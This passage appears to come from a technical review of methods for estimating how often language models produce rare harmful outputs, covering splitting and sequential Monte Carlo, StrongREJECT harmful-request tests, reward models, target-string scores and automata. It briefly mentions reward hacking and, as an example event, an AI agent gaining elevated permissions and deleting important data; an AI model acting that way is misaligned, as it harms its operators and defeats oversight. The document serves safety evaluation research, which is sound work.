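The gain of 23.6 for the classifier alone is almost certainly not real. Its 40 runs averaged 2.71 × 10⁻⁶, which is 88% below the reference. Since the method is unbiased, the missing probability must come from rare runs with very large estimates, and none of these occurred. If one run in 40 were of this kind, its estimate would have to be about 8 × 10⁻⁴ to make up the difference, and the gain would be about 0.1. The classifier's gain of 1.80 on the Ben and Tom prompt is also doubtful, because the average estimate there was 42% too low. A high gain is only credible if the average estimate is also close to the reference.

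The layer-4 version is more consistent, but on the last two prompts it does no better than naive sampling. For Ben and Tom, the researchers' comparison uses other versions, with gains of 5.6, 40 and 57. The gains of 40 and 57 depend on standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵, while the other 30 versions on that prompt have standard deviations from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. If both exponents were misprinted and the true values are ten times larger, the gains would be 0.4 and 0.6. Based on these experiments, someone choosing a version before seeing any results could expect a gain of around 1 or 2.

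Further tests on the "There was a…" prompt varied the settings one at a time. With 16 clusters instead of 12, the average estimate was 91% too low, and with four other clustering methods it was 78% to 90% too low. Liu and colleagues conclude that 12 clusters and k-means work best. But cutting the number of particles by only 16% also raised the error, from 10% to 95.5%. So small a cut should change the variance only slightly, so much of the difference between settings is probably due to chance.

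The stories are mostly harmless. One that the classifier labels toxic is about a girl who loves to suck her thumb. This does not invalidate a comparison of sampling methods, since they all use the same classifier. But verdicts that depend on a few suggestive words may be harder to predict than whether a model will help with a dangerous request.

### Harmful requests to larger models

The second set of experiments used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose classifier scores answers from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on one request from each of the benchmark's six categories. Each run had 1,024 particles, answers of 256 tokens and checkpoints every 16 tokens. The program clustered the last layer's hidden states up to token 96 and used the classifier after that. They did five runs per method and took the reference probabilities from 10,000 naive samples.

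The table shows the relative error of each method's average. The last column gives the calculated error that five naive runs of 1,024 samples would typically have against the same reference.

| Category | Reference probability | Classifier alone | Last layer, then classifier | Naive sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31.7% | 13.9% | 8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 45.6% | 15.8% | 7% |
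| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 61.2% | 25.6% | 27% |
| Non-violent crime | 0.83% | 43.9% | 16.9% | 15% |
| Sexual content | 1.24% | 23.4% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Violence | 0.43% | 64.9% | 21.6% | 21% |

The hidden states gave a smaller error than the classifier alone in all six categories, both with Llama and with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each comparison is between two sets of five runs and is weak evidence by itself, but twelve results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. With Llama, the classifier alone also did worse than the typical naive result in all six categories.

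It is much less clear whether the combined method beats naive sampling. Its errors average 17%, against a calculated 15% for naive sampling. These events are not very rare, so 1,024 naive samples already contain between 3 and 39 harmful answers on average, and splitting can't improve on that much. Gains calculated from the standard deviations range from 0.17 to 26, but five runs are too few to measure a spread. The gain of 26 comes from runs that agreed to within about 8%, even though the harmful outputs in each run had such unequal weights that they were equivalent to only about 1.35 equally weighted ones.

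Splitting also did little to make harmful answers more frequent. Their share of the output was 0.6 to 2.4 times what naive sampling would give. This is surprising, because the program groups prefixes by the classifier's own score at the last checkpoint, 16 tokens before the end. Since each group gets an equal share of the particles, a group of prefixes that already score as harmful should receive several percent of them, yet harmful answers never exceeded 3% of the output. Perhaps the verdict often changes in the last 16 tokens, or high-scoring prefixes rarely had a group to themselves, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

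### The comparison with learned proposals

Liu and colleagues compare their method with two that first learn a proposal: Zhao and colleagues' twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' LMTailRisk. To keep the total number of samples equal, they count the samples used to train the proposals. In the toxic-story task, each of these two methods used 10,240 samples to train its proposal and only 4,096 for the estimate.

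The result depends largely on whether the training samples are counted. On the cabinet prompt, the gains calculated from the standard deviations are 0.47 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.63 for LMTailRisk when all 14,336 samples count. If only the 4,096 samples used for the estimate count, the gains are 1.6 and 2.2, and LMTailRisk is level with the best weighted-ensemble version in the main comparison. The full count is right for someone who wants a single estimate. For someone who needs a very precise estimate for the same prompt, the training samples matter less because they can be spread over many more estimation samples.

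In the jailbreak task, the learned proposals had 768 samples for training and 256 for the estimate. If the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.25%, 768 of its samples contain only about two harmful answers to learn from. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero in every run for two of Llama's six requests. These results show that learned proposals do badly with a small budget, but they don't show how the proposals would do with a larger one.

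Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the run. Its particles come from the original model, so the program can apply a new threshold to the stored outputs and add up the weights again. On the rhinoceros prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which makes the event more than six times as likely. The layer-4 version's estimate then differed from the reference by 1.2%, compared with 60.9% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 58.1% for LMTailRisk. About 300 of the reference samples pass the lower threshold, so the reference is accurate to about 6%, and its error is too small to explain the difference between the methods. The proposals used by the other two methods had been trained to produce stories that score above 5, and rarely produced the milder ones that the new definition includes.

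## Can a reward model serve as the score?

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that rates the response's quality. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots on human preferences, so a reward model is often already available when someone wants to study rare outputs. The numbers are finely graded, which makes prefixes easy to rank. But most reward models learn from complete responses, and quality includes much more than avoiding one kind of harm.

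### What the reward measures

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A difference of 2 means people should prefer the response with the higher reward about 88% of the time.

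An answer can get a low reward because it is harmful, but also because it is dull, wrong or badly written. If the event is a harmful answer, a low-reward group will contain many clumsy but harmless prefixes, and copying them wastes computation. A more serious problem arises if the people who labelled the pairs valued helpfulness. A fluent, detailed answer to a dangerous request may then get a higher reward than a curt refusal, and the program will fail to copy the prefixes that lead to such answers.

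Some reward models are narrower. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa's *ToxicityModel* is a small classifier trained on toxic and non-toxic text, and it supplies an extra reward during chatbot training. Such a model is a harm classifier, so it has the same difficulties with fragments.

### Scoring a response before it ends

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Researchers disagree about what a step's score should mean. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) defines the ideal score as the probability that the steps so far are correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. If a solution opens with two correct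 steps towards a method that the model cannot carry out, those steps should score high under the first definition and low under the second. Only the second definition makes the score a prefix value, where the event is a correct final answer.

A prefix value also depends on which model writes the rest. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stronger model may have completed the solutions used to train a process reward model. A prefix can then get a high score even though the model under study would rarely finish it correctly.

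Prefix scorers are trained to predict the reward of the finished response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, explains that standard training uses only the output at the last token, so the outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties, one on the squared difference between the output at each token and the final reward, and one on the squared difference between outputs at neighbouring tokens. The ideal output at each token is then the average final reward over all continuations.

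Nikulkov trained several models on 90% of a set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred response higher; random guessing would give 50%. ImplicitPRM is an earlier method for getting a reward for every token from preference data.

| Base model | Standard, full response | Standard, first half | Nikulkov's method, first half | ImplicitPRM, first half |
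|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |

ImplicitPRM is less accurate than the standard models on full responses. This hardly matters for splitting, because the program can use one model to score prefixes and another to score full responses.

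*InCo-DPO* (2025) gives a more favourable result for an ordinary reward model. The reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two rewards were identical. The comparison also covered many prompts, and some of the correlation may come from prompts whose responses all get high or all get low rewards. A splitting program has to distinguish between prefixes of responses to the same prompt, and Nikulkov's test is closer to that task.

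### Ranking by reward or weighting by it

If the program sorts prefixes into levels by rank, only the order of the rewards matters, so rescaling them changes nothing. Sequential Monte Carlo often uses the reward as a weight instead, and copies each prefix in proportion to exp(b × reward). The scale b then decides how quickly the copies concentrate on a few prefixes. Suppose the program draws 100 copies from 100 prefixes of equal weight, and ten of the prefixes have a reward 2 points higher than the other 90. On average, those ten receive about 45 of the copies if b = 1 and about 98 if b = 3. The program then adjusts the copies' weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

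| | b = 0.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a high-reward prefix for each copy of a low-reward one | 2.7 | 403 |
| Expected copies from the 10 high-reward prefixes | 23 | 98 |
| Expected copies from the 90 low-reward prefixes | 77 | 2 |
| Weight of each high-reward copy | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Weight of each low-reward copy | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| Effective sample size | 84 | 10 |

The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared copying probabilities. It would be 100 if every prefix had the same chance of being copied.

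With b = 3, about two copies carry 90% of the total probability. In 11% of runs no low-reward prefix survives, and the weights then add up to only about 0.1. The estimate is still right on average, but one low-reward copy that ends in the event adds 0.41 to it. A weighted ensemble with a separate group for low-reward prefixes avoids this by always keeping some copies from each group.

Training a reward model does not determine the right b. At b = 1, a reward gap of 2 gives 7.4 times as many copies, which equals the odds that people prefer the higher-reward response. Those odds have no fixed relation to the chances of a rare event. If the higher-reward prefixes were 100 times as likely to end in the event, they should get ten times as many copies under the square-root rule for dividing particles, so b should be about 1.15. Estimating how much more likely they are takes trial runs on the specific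 prompt.

The weight exp(b × reward) may guide the copying, but it must not remain in the final estimate of an event's probability. Zhao and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also consider targets in which a function of the reward weights the finished text. If the exponential weight remained, the program would estimate the average of exp(b × reward) over the model's outputs. To estimate the event's probability, it has to divide out the guiding weights and count only the outputs that pass the threshold.

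### What happens when rewards guide mathematical reasoning

Most of the evidence on rewards for unfinished text comes from mathematics, where researchers use particle methods to find correct answers. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) scored partial solutions with a process reward model and copied them in proportion to the exponential of the score. With 64 particles per problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 74.4% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. A single attempt solved 49.9%, and a form of beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, solved 65.7%. The scores therefore contain useful information about how a solution will end.

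The researchers also compared four ways of scoring a partial solution on 100 problems. Giving the reward model the whole partial solution as if it were a single step worked best. The other three methods scored each step separately and used the product of the scores, the lowest score, or the last score.

When prefixes are copied by their full score in every round, the effect compounds. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and b is 1, a single round favours one prefix over another by a factor of at most 2.7. If a difference of 1 persists for ten rounds, the factor grows to about 22,000. A program can prevent this by using only the change in score since the previous round, so that a lasting difference counts once.

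In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well the scores match the chances of success. They took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens to 128 problems and used repeated sampling to estimate how often each would lead to a correct answer. The rewards were consistently too high. An equal excess in every reward would be harmless because it cancels out of the exponential weights. Harm occurs when rewards differ more than the real chances do, which is likely early on, when the text gives little evidence about the outcome. The program then copies a few prefixes many times and drops others that could have succeeded.

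On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, Giannone and colleagues found that runs with a larger effective sample size were more often correct. A hard problem could produce both collapse and failure, so this does not prove that one causes the other. Their intervention is better evidence. It reduces b whenever the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less during the first half of a run. In the example above with b = 3, the rule would cut the ratio of copies from 403 to about 1.9 at the start of a run.

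With Qwen3-1.7B and up to 12,000 tokens per solution, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.6% to 38.9%. With up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 20.0% to 18.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five particle budgets, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 25.1% on AIME 2025 but fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on AIME 2024. Giannone and colleagues add that the advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows, and that the method cannot correct a reward that is consistently wrong.

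Collapse also occurs without a reward model. In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues found that severe collapse strongly predicts failure in a method that favours solutions to which the language model gives a high probability. Zenn and Geiping (2026) report in *When are likely answers right?* that this probability is a poor indicator of correctness among answers to the same prompt.

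A program normally can't return to a prefix it has dropped. Tran and colleagues address this separate part of the problem with a method that keeps old prefixes available. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 49.1% | 13,634 |
| With old prefixes available | 52.3% | 17,641 |
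| With scores raised to a power | 51.1% | 17,358 |
| With both changes | 53.8% | 17,266 |

The improved versions generate more text, but that does not explain the whole gain. In another test, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with more particles used 30,382 tokens per problem and reached only 51.9%.

When the reward is the logarithm of the score, raising the score to a power has the same effect as increasing b. Tran and colleagues therefore gained accuracy by making the weights sharper, while Giannone and colleagues gained it by making them flatter. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups started from different weighting rules, but they don't support any general rule for choosing b. The evidence is also narrow, because the main results of Puri, Giannone and Tran and their colleagues all rely on one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

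### From one good answer to a probability

Higher accuracy on mathematics is weak evidence of a higher gain in splitting, because solving a problem takes only one correct solution, while estimating a probability requires accounting for how much probability each solution represents. The two tasks also involve very different chances of success, so a score that separates a 20% chance from a 60% chance may not separate 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻³.

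Splitting can collapse for the same reason, because exaggerated differences in reward lead to excessive copying whatever the purpose. Flattening the weights can also be used in splitting, because it only changes how many copies each prefix gets and so leaves the estimate unbiased.

The same is true of a look-ahead that Giannone and colleagues tested. The program extends each prefix by one step, scores the longer text, and uses that score to decide how many copies of the prefix to make. It then discards the extra step and samples new tokens from the original prefix. This requires additional sampling, but the score reflects a little more of how the prefix may continue.

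Returning to old prefixes is harder to adapt to splitting, because the surviving particles already represent the probability of the dropped ones. Bringing a dropped prefix back would count some probability twice unless the program also changed the other weights. Tran and colleagues correct their weights towards a distribution that depends on the reward scores, and they do not estimate how often the original model produces an event.

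### When the event is a reward threshold

A reward model is a reasonable choice when the reward itself defines the event. For example, a developer may want to know how often a chatbot's answers get a reward below −5 from the reward model used to train it. The program can then use the negative of the reward as its prefix score. The reward model's mistakes about finished answers don't matter in this case, just as a classifier's mistakes don't matter when the classifier defines the event.

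Early prefixes are still a problem, as Nikulkov's results for standard models show. A good prefix scorer helps, but it predicts the average final reward, not the chance of an extreme one. That chance also depends on the spread of the final rewards, which matters more the rarer the event is. Suppose the event is a reward above 6, and the final rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 from prefix A, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 from prefix B. The scorer ranks A higher, but B is about 4,700 times as likely to end in the event, because 6 is three standard deviations above B's mean and five above A's.

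The average final reward also depends on which model generates the continuation. Nikulkov's scorer was trained on responses that may develop differently from those of the model under study. In his tests, the scorer's outputs only approximated this average, with smaller errors for longer prefixes.

If the event is a very high reward, many outputs may pass the threshold by exploiting errors in the reward model, which Puri and colleagues call reward hacking. The estimate would be valid for how often outputs pass the threshold, but it would not measure how often the model writes excellent answers.

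For an event defined by a reward threshold, a sensible starting point is to score early prefixes with hidden states and later ones with the reward, a combination that Liu and colleagues used with classifiers. This does not require choosing b.

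## Does the log-probability of a target string show which prefixes are promising?

Harm classifiers and reward models are separate from the model under study. A simpler score uses only that model's own token probabilities. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot reveals a certain password, for example, can choose the password as a target string and check how probable the model finds it after each prefix. For a prefix x and a target with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score is

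s(x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | xt₁) + … + log P(tₙ | xt₁…tₙ₋₁)

This score is the log-probability that the model writes the target string immediately after the prefix. The model can compute it in one pass over the prefix with the string attached, without sampling. The score's usefulness depends on where the string has to appear and on whether the event is the string itself or a meaning that the string stands for.

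### Strings at a fixed position

If the output has to begin with the string, splitting is unnecessary, because the score of the empty prefix is the logarithm of p. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation this way. After one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B continues with the book's exact words with probability 0.143.

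That figure is for a model that draws each token from its 40 most probable candidates. The score has to use the same sampling settings as the model under study. With top-40 sampling, a string has probability zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40.

The string may also have to come at a fixed later position. In the infilling experiments of *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the model writes a passage that has to lead to a given ending, and the probability of that ending determines the passage's final weight. Once the passage is complete, this probability equals the prefix value. Before then, s(x) measures how likely the ending is to come next, which would be too early.

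### Now or eventually

More often the string may appear anywhere in the output. The prefix value is then a sum over positions:

v(x) = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L

Here h_k is the probability that the string first starts k positions from now, and L is the number of positions left. The score s(x) gives only the first term, h₁ = exp(s(x)).

The computation needed to evaluate the later terms exactly grows exponentially with the number of positions ahead, as *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) shows. For GPT-2, the probability that a token first appears three positions ahead is a sum over about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens in between.

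The first term can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the event is the word "theorbo" (a kind of large lute) starting at one of the next 20 positions.

| Prefix | Probability that the word comes next | Log-probability | Probability that it comes later | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister plays the" | 10⁻⁴ | −9.2 | almost 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "The early-music group tuned up, and" | 10⁻⁷ | −16.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

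An instrument would fit next in the sentence about the sister, but the text will probably move on to something else. An instrument would not fit next in the sentence about the group, but the word has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of starting at each of the 19 later positions. The prefix about the group is nearly four times as likely to lead to the event, yet its score is much lower.

If a program copies prefixes in proportion to exp(s), the first prefix gets 1,000 copies for each copy of the second. If half of all prefixes resemble the first, half resemble the second, and there is no other checkpoint, the gain is about 0.0025, or 400 times worse than naive sampling. Even with the exact prefix values, the program would reach a gain of only 1.1, because the two values are so close.

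### Partly written strings, length and tokens

The score also fails when the model has already written part of the string. Suppose the target is "the king is dead" and a prefix ends in "the king is". The formula then gives the probability of continuing to "the king is the king is dead", which is tiny, although only the word "dead" is missing. The program should score only the missing part. Once the string is complete, the event is certain, so the score should stay at 0, the logarithm of 1.

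Yang and colleagues use a score of this kind for events in which several tokens must appear in a given order, with other text allowed between them. At each position, the score takes the log-probability of the next token still required, and it adds nothing once all of them have appeared.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, so that long strings are not at a disadvantage, can reverse the ranking of prefixes if their missing parts differ in length. A single missing token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6. Four missing tokens with probability 0.05 each have a total of −12.0 but an average of −3.0. The average ranks the four-token case higher, although it is 1,600 times less probable. If every prefix has the same whole string ahead of it, dividing leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes exponential weights flatter.

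Tokens cause a further difficulty because a model can often produce the same text from different token sequences. A word may be one token after a space and two after a quotation mark, and the score for one version leaves out the others. Alpay and Kilictas (2026) point out in *LatticeBridge* that tracking a phrase token by token can fail when a token contains only part of the phrase or runs past its end, so their program tracks characters instead.

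Some targets are fragments of words. Yang and colleagues study the token "iminary", for example, which normally completes a word such as "preliminary". Its probability may stay low until the model has written the start of the word, and by then it is too late for splitting to help much.

### When many strings count

If any of several strings counts as the event, the program should add their probabilities and then take the logarithm. The sum is the exact probability that one of them comes next, provided that no string on the list begins with another. If the program averaged the logarithms instead, one very improbable string could pull down the score of a prefix that makes another string likely.

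The list is hard to make. In the *Gatsby* example, Cooper and colleagues count continuations that differ from the book by only a few tokens. Just three of them, including the exact text, have a combined probability of 0.358, so the exact text accounts for at most 40% of the total. For some other passages, the exact text has probability 0 while the near matches together exceed 0.85, so a score based on the exact text alone would be useless.

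There are too many near matches to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token string has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues therefore use beam search, ranked by the model's probabilities, and add up the probabilities of the near matches it finds. For one passage with a probability of about 0.01, their sum was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 naive samples and took about as much compute as 20 samples. The sum is a lower bound, and it is close because memorisation concentrates the probability on a few strings. If the event can happen in many improbable ways, beam search will miss most of them.

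### When the string stands for a meaning

A harmful answer can take far more forms than a memorised passage. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tests whether models give instructions for making dangerous substances. One test's target is a sentence naming two household products. The model can compute that sentence's probability in one pass, but a sentence that names the products in the opposite order is just as informative and does not match the target.

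Jones and colleagues also use the probability of a single keyword from the sentence, given the words before it. This takes equally little compute, but it works only if the user can write the start of the answer for the model. To find out how often the keyword appears anywhere in an answer, they had to sample 100 or 500 answers for each query. Even then, the presence of a keyword doesn't distinguish instructions from a warning that names the same product.

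A missing variant harms splitting most when it branches off early. If two wordings share their opening paragraphs, a score for one also favours many prefixes that lead to the other. But a score for an answer written as a numbered list may rank the prefixes of one written as a short story near the bottom throughout.

### A test on rare tokens

Yang and colleagues tried the log-probability of a target token as the score in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, where the event was that the token appears at least once in the output. To make the score account for tokens beyond the next one, the program extended each prefix by two tokens in 20 different ways, recorded the target's log-probability at each step, and averaged the results. This did not change the language model's own probabilities.

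Over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method's efficiency averaged 0.87 times that of naive sampling. Repeated copying had concentrated the particles on a few high-scoring prefixes, so their continuations had little variety. The researchers dropped the method from their main comparison.

The true result may be worse than 0.87. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of samples needed to bring 95% of the estimates within a chosen factor of the reference. If a method doesn't reach this target within its budget, they add simulated naive samples until it does. A method that contributed nothing would therefore still get a ratio fairly close to 1. If they calculated the 0.87 in the same way, it could hide a complete failure on some events. The look-ahead also takes a lot of computation, because 20 continuations of two tokens each require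 40 tokens per prefix, four times the length of the shortest outputs in their experiments.

Two features of the score may explain the poor result. One is the wide range of log-probabilities for rare tokens. If these are normally distributed across prefixes with a standard deviation of 2, copying in proportion to probability at a single checkpoint reduces the effective sample size of a large population to about 2% of its particles. With a standard deviation of 3, it falls to about one particle in 8,000.

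The other is averaging logarithms. Suppose the target token has probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰ at the next two positions after one prefix, and 10⁻⁵ at both positions after another. The second prefix has the higher average logarithm, but the first is about 500 times as likely to produce the token within two steps. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm would rank the prefixes correctly.

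The score carries some information, since Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, successfully used the same log-probabilities to train a proposal. A weighted ensemble would prevent the collapse, but it would not make the score informative more than two tokens ahead.

A separate test used the target token's average log-probability to guide a random walk over complete ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. At each step, the program cut the output at a random position and had the model write a new ending. The walk favoured outputs in which the target token was more probable, whether or not it appeared.

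| Event probability | Share of visited outputs in the event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The score made the two most common events 1.7 and 5.8 times as frequent. The zeros are weak evidence that it fails on the rarer events, because each estimate used only 128,000 outputs. Even a sixfold increase in frequency would have produced only one or two hits for the event at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and probably none for the two rarer events. The results suggest that the score favors promising prefixes, but too weakly to produce very rare events.

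### Strings that are too broad or too narrow

A target string used as a proxy for an event will rarely match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues examined this mismatch by training a proposal for GPT-2 Small to produce the token "connect" more often, then using it to estimate the probabilities of five events. One event required only "connect". Some of the others also accepted alternative tokens, so the target was narrower than the event, and the rest required additional tokens, so the target was broader. The error was smallest when the target matched the event exactly and grew as the target became narrower or broader than the event.

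These results, which the researchers call preliminary, concern one token and a trained proposal. Unlike splitting, which never changes the model's probabilities, a proposal can make the alternative wordings rarer than they are in the original model. In splitting, a target that is too narrow misses promising prefixes, which is usually worse than the false alarms from a target that is too broad.

It is therefore usually safer to choose a string that every harmful output must contain, even if many harmless ones contain it too. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that obtains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. The delete command is necessary, so it is a reasonable target, although many attempts to delete data will lack the permissions. A two-stage score would be better for splitting, because an agent that already has the permissions is closer to the event than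 one without them.

### Progress that a program can track exactly

For some events, a program can compute exactly how much is still missing. A finite automaton reads a text from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. To detect a word, it needs one state for each number of letters matched so far. Alpay and Kilictas build such automata for phrases that a text must contain, and count the characters still missing. Every 12 tokens, their program ranks the particles by a combination of weight and remaining distance, and refills the population with copies of the best fifth.

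On 993 tasks that each required up to three given phrases, this produced a text with all the phrases 75.8% of the time. The best of 16 ordinary samples never contained them all. The program also raises the probability of useful tokens directly, so the improvement is not due to splitting alone. Alpay and Kilictas describe their splitting step as a way to direct the search, not as an exact sampler, so the success rate does not measure how often the original model would include the phrases.

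The distance to completion also differs from the probability of completion. A text that ends in "theo" has four of the seven letters of "theorbo", but the model will probably complete it as "theory" or "theology".

Sun and Meel (2026) give a more extreme case in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. One program they tested blocks only tokens that would make a required pattern impossible. When required to use a word on both sides of "and", it generated a sentence, repeated "end" 46 times, and met the requirement just before the length limit. The automaton correctly indicated throughout that success was still possible.

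A hidden Markov model can supply the missing probabilities. It is a much simpler text model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the one before. Researchers train it on samples from the language model. Let W_t(z, a) be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the automaton, if the hidden state is z and the automaton is in state a after t tokens. Then

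W_t(z, a) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(u | z′) × W_{t+1}(z′, a′)

The sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and every token u, and a′ is the automaton's state after it reads u. At the end of the text, W is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. This is the same backward recursion as for the prefix value, but over pairs of hidden and automaton states instead of whole texts. With 128 hidden states and 50 automaton states, there are only 6,400 pairs at each position. To score a prefix, the program averages W over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the prefix.

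*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this calculation for deterministic automata, which have at most one next state for each token. Such an automaton needs about 2ᵏ states to check whether the k-th token from the end is a certain keyword. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once, needs only about k. Sun and Meel extend the method to nondeterministic automata by estimating the sums by sampling. In 232 cases where they could also compute the exact answer, the largest error was about 0.3%.

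In a test of 500 requirements with the language model Gemma-4-E2B, the program that uses the likelihood of success and the one that only blocks impossible tokens both met all 500. A judge model rated the first program's texts 2.48 and the second's 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 4, so using the likelihood of success evidently produces more natural text.

Sun and Meel use these probabilities to change which tokens the model chooses, but a splitting program could use them as prefix scores. Their accuracy guarantee covers only the hidden Markov model, which may differ considerably from the language model. In splitting, these differences would only raise the variance.

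Nested structures such as matching brackets need a more powerful machine. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to deterministic pushdown automata, which add a stack to track what is still open. For context-free grammars in general, Sun and Meel report that the best known approximation with a guarantee takes time proportional to the 57th power of the text's length, which is too slow to use in practice.

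### Why harm seldom has this form

An automaton needs a definition that a program can check symbol by symbol. Some harmful events have one, such as an agent issuing a specific command or a chatbot revealing a stored password. A very simple classifier can also allow exact tracking. Yang and colleagues use a profanity classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each token, so the running total shows how far a prefix is from the threshold. But the total doesn't show how likely the model is to write the words needed to reach the threshold.

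Most harm depends on what the words mean together. The classifiers for it are neural networks, and their results do not reduce to a small set of states.

A hand-written prefix check can still help when the full definition is too complex to track. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, steer small models towards grammatical patterns such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While the model writes, a check that takes little compute looks for cues such as the word "enjoy". A parser then checks the finished text for the pattern. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this method raised the share of texts containing the required pattern from 58% to as much as 98%.

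The method works because the cue is nearly always part of the pattern and the model easily supplies the rest. For a harmful request, a comparable cue might be a numbered list of steps or the name of a key ingredient. Such cues could separate some promising prefixes from refusals, but they would miss answers in an unexpected format.

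## Can the probability of eventual harm be learned?

Harm classifiers, reward models and target strings are all proxies for the prefix value. A program can also estimate the prefix value directly, either by having the model finish each prefix many times or by training a neural network on prefixes with known outcomes. Both approaches need examples of harmful outputs, and ordinary sampling produces almost none when the event is rare.

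### Finishing each prefix many times

The earlier method, which lets the model finish a prefix m times and counts the harmful results, estimates the prefix's value v with a relative standard error of √((1 − v)/(mv)). *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) studies the same problem for molecules and points out that m has to grow in proportion to 1/v. With far fewer continuations, the estimate is usually zero. The table shows the case of m = 100.

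| Prefix value | Chance that all 100 continuations are harmless | Smallest non-zero estimate, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.003% | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 37% | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 90% | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Most of the prefixes that a splitting program has to tell apart would get an estimate of zero, and the few with a hit would get estimates far above their true values.

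Taking more continuations per prefix soon uses more computation than it saves. In the earlier two-step example, one prefix in 1,000 is vulnerable, and a vulnerable prefix has value 10⁻³. With 1,000 continuations per prefix, the program would still miss 37% of the vulnerable ones, which limits the gain to about 2.7. Each particle would take as much computation as about 500 complete outputs. The average of all those continuations is already an unbiased estimate of p, so a program that used them only to guide copying would waste most of the computation.

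### A classifier of eventual outcomes

A network can pool evidence across prefixes. If 1,000 similar prefixes each have a 10⁻³ probability of eventual harm, sampling one continuation from each gives about one harmful output in total. These samples provide little evidence about any single prefix, but a network that recognises the similarity can learn their average probability.

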